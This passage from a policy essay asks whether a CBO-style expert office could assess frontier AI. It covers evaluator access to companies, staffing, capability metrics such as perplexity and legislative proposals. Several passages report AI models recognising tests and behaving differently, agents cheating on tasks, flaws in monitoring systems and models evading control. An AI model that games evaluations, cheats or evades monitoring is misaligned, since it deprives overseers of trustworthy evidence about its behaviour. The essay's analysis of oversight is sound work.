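Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has not published its evidence. It may have had good reason to fire the three, since companies need to stop employees from passing on secrets. But even if it did, employees who don't know what they are allowed to disclose will probably say less to evaluators.

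A legal right for employees to speak to the advisory body would help. California's 2025 frontier AI law (SB 53) protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients. A law could include a public advisory body in such a list and also protect routine answers to its questions, so that employees could explain how a monitoring system works without having to become whistleblowers.

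### Four ways to get information from a company

| Route | What the office can see | Can the company refuse? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Whatever the company offers | Yes | A company with something to hide can stay out |
| Evaluators placed inside the company | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | Yes, unless a law requires it | The company sets the terms and can end them |
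| Statutory reporting | The incidents and risk assessments that the law lists | No | The company writes the reports |
| Subpoena | Existing documents and testimony | Not lawfully, unless a court agrees | It is slow, and the office must know what to ask for |

CAISI and its British counterpart rely on companies to grant them access voluntarily. This arrangement needs no legislation and can start quickly, and companies may speak more freely to an evaluator that cannot punish them. But the evaluator has to stay on good terms with the company and may hesitate to publish something that would end the relationship.

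Evaluators can see much more when they are placed inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered such access in September as part of a wider plan to slow AI development. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

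Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in that tier by reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI first tried embedded evaluation in July and August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system it uses to monitor agents. The researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

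In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on thezvi, reports these terms and welcomes the agreements, but finds them weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

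Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is more critical, objecting that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams and choose which employees they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The confirmation rule could prevent errors when one employee misremembers or misunderstands something. But if OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo may interview, it has much influence over what Apollo can learn from staff.

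Statutory reporting can cover companies that would never invite an evaluator in. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. An advisory body can use these reports to decide where to look, but it still needs another way to find incidents that a company missed or decided not to count.

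A subpoena can compel documents and testimony from a company that refuses every other request. But it yields only information that already exists, and an AI evaluator often needs to run a new experiment on a model. A company can also fight a subpoena in court while it trains its next model.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges, a fierce critic of the idea, correctly replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot send its supervisors away. A public body could have what METR lacks if the law gave it a right to place staff inside companies, required companies to report incidents, and reserved subpoenas for disputes. It would not need the power to block models to have these rights.

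### Finding and keeping independent staff

Evaluators inside a company can still have more material than they can read. Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the investigators, later said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. METR has only about 35 employees, far fewer than CBO.

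Hiring more people is expensive. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while AI companies advertise salaries well above $300,000 for researchers, and shares can add much more. CAISI's budget of about $15 million would not pay for many people at those rates. Congress lets several financial regulators pay more than the ordinary scale, and it could let the office do the same. That would narrow the gap but not close it, so the office would also have to attract people who care about the work and want access to systems they could not study at a university.

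An AI advisory body could also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and many nonprofits can lend employees to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, and can continue to pay them. The act does not cover loans from ordinary companies. That exclusion seems wise for an AI office, because a researcher on loan from a developer would expect to return there. That researcher could explain how training works but should not judge the safeguards of the developer or its competitors.

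METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but its critics still see conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It also accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Gyges argues that the tokens could be worth millions of dollars and that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

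METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that these ties don't control its conclusions. They could still affect which questions it asks or how it words an awkward finding, and METR might not notice. A public office could avoid several of these problems by paying for its own use of the models, publishing its staff's interests, and selecting the evaluators, which the companies now do themselves.

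Recruits from industry would have to sell their shares or stay away from work that could affect the shares' value. They should also stay away from decisions about a recent employer for a fixed period. A written rule would protect the recruits as well. Collin Burns's past job at Anthropic was reportedly one reason he lost the top post at CAISI, and no published rule said what past employment was acceptable.

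Cooling-off rules restrict what staff can do after they leave. Senior staff from CBO and GAO may not lobby their old office for a year, but a similar rule would not stop an AI evaluator from taking a job with a company whose model they had just assessed. The rule for senior federal bank examiners is a better fit, because they must wait a year before working for a bank they were recently responsible for examining.

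Such a rule would restrict an AI evaluator more than a bank examiner, who has many other banks to choose from. Someone who had assessed all the leading developers would be unable to work for any of them for a year, in a field where skills go out of date quickly. The office might have to pay departing staff for some of that time, or assign each evaluator to only one or two companies. The second option is cheaper, but evaluators would know less about how the companies compare.

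## Where does the budget analogy break down?

Four features of public money make CBO's work possible:

- **One unit that adds up.** A farm subsidy and a submarine have little in common, but CBO can state both in dollars, add them together and compare the total with a limit.
- **An agreed baseline.** CBO normally measures a bill against current law. Congress can argue over that choice, as it did in 2025, but both sides know what the alternatives are.
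- **Outcomes that arrive every year.** The Treasury reports what the government spent and collected, and CBO compares its projections with the result.
- **A subject that does not react to measurement.** Legislators redraft bills to get better scores, but a pension costs the same whether or not anyone forecast it.

Frontier AI falls short on all four. The lack of yearly outcomes is probably a harder problem than the missing unit, which gets most of the attention.

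### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the AI measure most like a dollar, because a company can calculate it and add it up. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

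California's SB 53 uses that figure to define a frontier model, and New York amended its own law in March 2026 to match California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. This threshold works only if training a model with more computation reliably makes it more capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that companies were also getting better answers by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute.

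On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish thinks this change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

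Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that exceeded the threshold, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Lowering the threshold would only postpone the problem. If algorithms keep improving, legislators will have to keep lowering it, and each reduction will cover more models that pose little danger.

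Companies can also dispute what counts toward a model's cost or compute. A developer may train a model several times and discard the failures, or use one model to generate training data for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations would let developers hide much of their work from oversight. CBO faces a similar question when it decides whether money counts as federal, but it can draw on decades of precedent.

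### Combining test scores

Tests measure what a model can do, rather than the compute that went into it. The best-known attempt to combine test results is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Models are given different tests, so a simple average would favor those given easier ones. The index instead estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the published results. A model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty matches its ability, and higher on easier tests.

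This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, but it does not produce a unit like the dollar. An earlier version of the scale put average progress at about 0.6 units a year, whereas leading models now score well above 100. Both versions are valid because the choice of scale is arbitrary, as it is with temperature. But two models that score 130 do not add up to one that scores 260, and nobody can say how much more dangerous ten extra points make a model.

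The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is almost as wide as the gap between Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's own version of the index. If a law set a limit at 155, an office could not tell whether Gemini 3 Pro had crossed it.

A single index also hides differences between skills. A model could be mediocre at most subjects but unusually good at designing pathogens, and its overall score would reveal little of that danger. Budget totals hide details too, but CBO can always break a total into parts that are also measured in dollars.

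Every index depends on tests that distinguish between models, and tests stop doing this as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, came out in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. Around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their results, according to Understanding AI, a newsletter.

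ARC-AGI-3 became outdated much faster. It tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

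An advisory body that adopted this test in the spring would have needed a new one before the end of the year, because once a model scores 100 percent, even a much better model can only match it. The same model's score also varied by almost 30 points depending on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, so which company was ahead depended on whether the comparison allowed for OpenAI's adaptations.

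### Timing the tasks

METR tries to avoid this ceiling by measuring the length of tasks models can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" can in principle keep rising as long as someone can supply longer tasks. Hours are also easier for a legislator to understand than points on an index.

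However, longer tasks are expensive to create because someone has to work out how long a person would take to do them. METR itself reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that models do much worse on messy work inside companies. Naam does not blame the people who built the benchmarks, who had no data on such work when they started.

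OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which gives some idea of that messier work, estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single time horizon would average these rates together, although a government worried about AI improving itself would want to know each one.

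The measures give different estimates of how fast AI is improving. The best score on Epoch's index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizon began rising 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI made this comparison using the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same doubling would look like ever-faster growth. Economists argue about why growth has changed, but they don't usually have to decide first whether to measure it in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars.

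### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a common yardstick. Companies train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, before they train it to follow instructions or solve problems. Perplexity measures how well the model has learned to predict text.

At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call it the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

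Those two numbers come from OpenAI's tests of its own models on text from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

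Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity is appealing because it has stayed informative while one benchmark after another has stopped being useful. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

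The proposal is still incomplete. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. The milestone for crossing a limit is also undefined, and nobody is assigned to verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Pachocki acknowledged perplexity's weaknesses. It does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses improvements that come after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller drops may bring larger gains in ability, so a drop of a hundredth of a point may correspond to a different gain each year.

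Companies also test on different texts, and they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.1. The second model looks worse, but its total loss is 220 against 225, so it predicted the passage slightly better. An outside body could fix both problems by measuring loss per character on a secret text of its own, but it would need access to every company's pretrained models.

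### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised OpenAI for releasing data that companies rarely share, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most important is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

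| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss shows roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

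Loss is also easy to manipulate. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable, and Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Congress does something similar when it lowers the score of a tax cut by giving it an expiry date. But anyone can read that date in the bill, whereas only the company's staff would know why its loss had gone up.

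Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more dangerous.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its capability scores come from its own index, with different models tested under different settings. But the loss figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI itself, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of later training. Kaplan's figures show how much it misses, and they are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki, however, wanted to use other measurements as well.

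OpenAI's data supports Kaplan's caution in another way. The post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, but had barely lower perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Other measures of capability did not speed up to match, and researchers have not agreed on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Perplexity therefore understated progress for years and may now be overstating it.

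Kaplan would track loss alongside a score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is sensible, but it gives up the main advantage of a budget score, which is that it is a single number. If two of the four measures rise and two fall, someone has to decide which matter more.

### What would have happened anyway?

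An AI office would need its own baseline. If Congress asked how much a testing requirement would reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the office would have to project what companies would build, and what attackers would do, without the requirement.

Recent trends are a poor guide to AI progress. From 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. An analyst who extended that line in February would have expected a drop of about 0.02 over the next ten months. At the new rate, the drop was about 0.13. CBO's projections sometimes fail badly too, as in the pandemic, but most of the budget is far steadier than AI progress, partly because most of next year's pensioners are already drawing pensions this year.

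The right comparison also depends on other companies' models. A model that can help with cyberattacks adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally good one, but a lot if they cannot. A developer will prefer to compare its new model with its competitors' best, while a regulator might prefer to compare it with the developer's previous model. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give very different answers, as the two scores of the 2025 tax law did.

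Congress could at least partly solve this problem by writing a baseline for AI into law, as it did for the budget in 1985. It might require evaluators to compare each new model with the most capable one that anyone can already download. This rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the $50 million rule for expiring programmes. Analysts could then debate an estimate without first having to agree on a baseline.

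### Ten quiet years

Some AI forecasts, such as a forecast of next year's best test score, are as easy to check as a budget projection. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check because, even if the risk is alarmingly high, the expected result in almost any year is that no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose that one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent. If the yearly chance is *p* and stays the same, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table adds a third expert, who is more optimistic than either:

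| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.99 |
| 1 percent | 0.90 |
| 10 percent | 0.35 |

Now suppose that ten years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this outcome was 0.90 under the 1 percent forecast and 0.35 under the 10 percent one, so it favours the lower forecast by only about 2.6 to 1. A legislator who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now be about 72 percent confident in the lower one. Another legislator, who had thought the higher forecast four times as likely to be right, should still favour it by about 3 to 2, so the two would still disagree after a decade of evidence.

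Suppose one forecast of the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent and another is 10 percent. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecast by only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), so starting from even odds, it takes 32 years to reach 20 to 1. Separating a forecast of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent to the same degree would take more than 300 years. A catastrophe would immediately shift the odds by a factor of 10 towards the 10 percent forecast over the 1 percent one, but by then it would be too late to use the information.

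CBO, by contrast, can check dozens of budget lines every year. If 40 lines each provided evidence as weak as one quiet year gives an AI office, a single year's evidence would favour the better forecaster by about 45 to 1. The real figure would be lower, because a recession pushes many lines in the same direction, but CBO would still learn far more in one year than an AI office could in ten quiet ones.

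Even this comparison makes the AI office's position look better than it is, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years. Models will change between 2026 and 2036, and a decade without incidents from weaker models would be little evidence about the risk from stronger ones.

The difficulty affects credibility as well as accuracy. Critics can check CBO's published errors for signs that they favour a party. If an AI office consistently exaggerated the risk of catastrophe to please one party, or understated it to please the industry, its record might look the same in both cases.

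### When a model recognises the test

An AI model that detects a test may do what it predicts the evaluator wants, a problem CBO does not face when it analyses a budget.

Tests can overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they knew someone was checking. The models that did better in the tests generally did better in real use too, so the tests could still rank models, but an evaluator who reported the test result as the real-world rate of misbehaviour would have overstated it.

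More capable models are also better at detecting artificial data and other signs of a test. An environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may not to the next, so evaluators have to keep making their tests more realistic. This makes results hard to compare across years, because both the model and the test have changed.

Politicians also react to the measures used to assess their budget plans. Dutch parties aimed for the smallest gain that would earn an upward arrow, and British chancellors adjust their plans to fit the OBR's forecast. But the public accounts eventually show what those plans cost. In AI testing, the system itself may react to the test, and no equivalent accounts show how it behaves when unobserved. The closest substitute is records from real use, which the companies hold.

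### How much of the method survives?

Defenders of the analogy can point out that budget offices also have to estimate uncertain behaviour, sometimes with very little evidence, as CBO did for terrorism insurance, and that Congress uses the estimates anyway.

This shows that a respected office can publish a number under great uncertainty and still be useful. But CBO had already built its reputation on thousands of ordinary estimates, most of them about more predictable things. An office that began by estimating catastrophic risk would have no such record.

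An AI advisory body could build a track record by also forecasting things that happen soon and often. Each January, it might forecast how many serious incidents companies would report that year and which tests models would master. Observers could then check whether it was consistently too alarmed or too relaxed. A good record on these questions would be only modest evidence that its forecasts of catastrophes were reliable, since skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another.

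Another reply is that the office need not give a single figure. It could use terms with fixed meanings, saying that it has "low confidence" that a safeguard works, or that a model is "likely" to help an amateur attack a power grid. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent. If the office applied that definition accurately, at least 66 percent of the things it called likely would turn out to be true.

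Words like "likely" avoid false precision, and they suit findings that experts can later confirm, such as whether a safeguard held up. They do not help with forecasts of catastrophe, because checking those forecasts still requires many outcomes. They also work badly as procedural triggers. If a law restricted every model that was "likely" to cause serious harm, companies and officials would argue over whether the probability was 64 or 67 percent.

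The most promising reply is that an office could measure narrower things, such as the number of incidents companies report, the computing power they use, or how often a hired team manages to break into their systems. The security company Gray Swan, for example, measured how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

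Rates like these are useful because people can work out their consequences. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities to cheat in a day, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean about a 55 percent chance of at least one instance. At 4.1 percent, at least one instance would be almost certain. The number of opportunities here is hypothetical, but an office could get the real one from a company's records and check the prediction within weeks.

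Counts still need careful interpretation. Reported incidents may rise because models have become more dangerous, more people are using them, or companies have become more honest. A company that looks hard for problems can appear worse than one that doesn't look. CBO rarely has this difficulty, because the Treasury records payments whether or not anyone looks for them.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), the analyst Ben Lorica argues that two things deserve at least as much attention as model performance: how much of the work of building new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Both are closer to what governments worry about than a perplexity score is. But no formula combines them with incident counts and cheating rates into one total, so an AI office would have to publish a set of indicators and explain what it thinks they mean together.

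### AI in CBO's own forecasts

Faster productivity growth raises incomes and profits, and therefore tax revenue, so CBO has to forecast AI's effect on the economy in any ten-year budget projection, even if it forecasts very little effect. These projections are a useful test of the analogy because they apply CBO's established methods to a technology whose effects are uncertain.

Suppose one economist expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to economic growth and another expects it to add a full point. After ten years, AI would have made the economy about 1 percent larger in the first case and about 10 percent larger in the second. The difference would be trillions of dollars a year, and a good part of it would reach the Treasury in taxes.

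Even with an agreed unit and statistics published on schedule, a wrong forecast about AI would be hard to distinguish from a normal error for the first several years. The two economists differ by 0.9 percentage points of growth a year, and CBO's five-year growth forecasts have typically missed by 0.8 points for ordinary reasons.

Even after a decade, two analysts might disagree about what caused economic growth. If growth turned out a percentage point higher, one might credit AI and the other investment or deregulation. This is mostly not a problem for CBO, because the government collects the same tax revenue whatever the cause. CBO could project revenue correctly while being wrong about AI. The disagreement would be a bigger problem for an office that monitors AI, because Congress would be asking it about the causes.

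### How much risk is acceptable?

Even if all these problems disappeared and every expert agreed that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent, legislators who accepted that estimate could still vote differently. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10 percent. One legislator might find this intolerable and vote to halt development. Another might accept it because AI could cure diseases that kill millions of people, or because a hostile country might otherwise develop advanced AI first.

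The budget analogy holds fairly well for risk limits. CBO estimates what a tax cut would cost, and Congress decides whether the cut is worth the money. A risk limit would need the same division of work, with experts estimating the risk and elected politicians deciding how much to accept.

The proposals for perplexity limits blur that division. Choosing 0.70 instead of 0.68 would decide how much unknown risk the public should bear in exchange for more capable models, even though it would look like a technical decision. Under Pachocki's plan, the developers would make that choice. Altman and Brockman wrote that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". They did not say how society would answer it, and Congress has not set a limit.

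## What would an AI counterpart look like, and how do the proposals compare?

Six recent proposals would create an expert body for frontier AI or strengthen an existing one. The mildest would give legislators an office to answer their questions, and the strongest would let the government stop a company from training its next model. The proposals differ in who appoints the people in charge, what those people can see, what they produce, what their findings trigger, and who could shut the body down.

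### An office for Congress

On October 29, 2026, four House Democrats and one Republican introduced H.R. 10946. The bill would revive OTA, the technology office Congress stopped funding in 1995, as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has proposed similar bills since 2019. His 2023 version had 11 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law, has joined him on the new bill.

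According to MeriTalk, the bill would have a board of House and Senate members from both parties set priorities and approve major assessments, much as OTA's board did. The main change is a faster service that needs no board approval. Any member or committee could ask for help with a technology or a draft bill, and the office would have to reply within 14 calendar days. OTA was slow and most new members in 1995 had never dealt with it, so this service seems like a sensible response to those problems.

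The difficulty is funding. The bill specifies none, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent request at $6 million. At CBO's cost per employee, that would pay for about 23 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a month, the office would have to write nearly 250 replies every two weeks, in addition to its long assessments.

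The board would also have to balance, as far as practicable, the number of assessments it does for each party. The director would publish a yearly count, so anyone could see whether one party was getting most of them. But a count is a crude measure, and the rule might delay a useful study because the party requesting it had already received its share.

The office could borrow experts from universities and industry for up to a year, with measures to prevent or reduce conflicts of interest. Most OTA assessments took longer than a year, so some of these experts would leave before their study was finished.

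The office would rely mainly on information from federal agencies, public research and voluntary disclosures from companies, although its board could issue subpoenas, as OTA's board could.

The *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a smaller alternative, an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The office would direct members' questions to experts at the Congressional Research Service and GAO, and do its own research only when neither could help. This would make existing expertise easier to find, but would give Congress no new way to learn what happens inside AI companies.

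### A British watchdog modelled on the OBR

The think tank Policy Exchange has suggested an Office for Superintelligence modelled on the OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog. In the report, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, former Downing Street adviser de Minckwitz (2025) argues that the British state is badly matched to the speed and scale of technological change.

An AI office closely modelled on the OBR would have a head chosen by a minister, and a parliamentary committee would have to consent to the appointment and any dismissal. The office would see the government's plans and publish forecasts on fixed dates. It would be much better protected than CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, whose heads have no such safeguard.

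But the OBR's forecasts matter largely because the government has fiscal rules and can be seen to break them. AI policy has no equivalent rules, so ministers would first have to write some. They might promise, for example, to have a tested plan for protecting hospitals before models reached a specified level of skill at cyberattacks, and the new body would report whether they were on course.

An office like this would judge the government's preparations and leave the companies' safeguards to someone else. This job is narrower but more practical, because most of the evidence would be in government departments rather than in private firms on another continent.

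### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would make the biggest AI developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and their duties increase with size:

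| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that the company follows it |
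| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

A verifier would have to judge a company's framework itself, whereas an auditor could fully approve a company for following a weak one. The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, to staff and to systems, including models that the company uses only internally. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and the company would publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days.

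Under the verifier's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading control. The bill therefore lets a private organisation make a political choice about how much risk to accept. CBO has always avoided verdicts like this.

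A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. GAO would report every year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry.

A serious flaw in the computing threshold is that the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. As better algorithms let companies build capable models with less computation, more of these models would fall outside the law.

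Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He says competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. Other legislators would rely more on government. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would have NIST, CAISI's parent agency, develop ways to discover and control AI agents.

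### A panel that judges companies' answers

The body that Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* would never test a model. AI companies would answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What will the company do if AI starts producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

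A panel of five to seven people would publish its view on whether each reply from a company was a real answer. A real answer would name a person, a date and a number that someone else can measure, and would describe a way of stopping the model that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that had done neither could also pass by admitting it. The reply "Our leadership can pause any model" would fail. A reply would do much better if it named the executive who had held that power since March and said how many training runs she had stopped.

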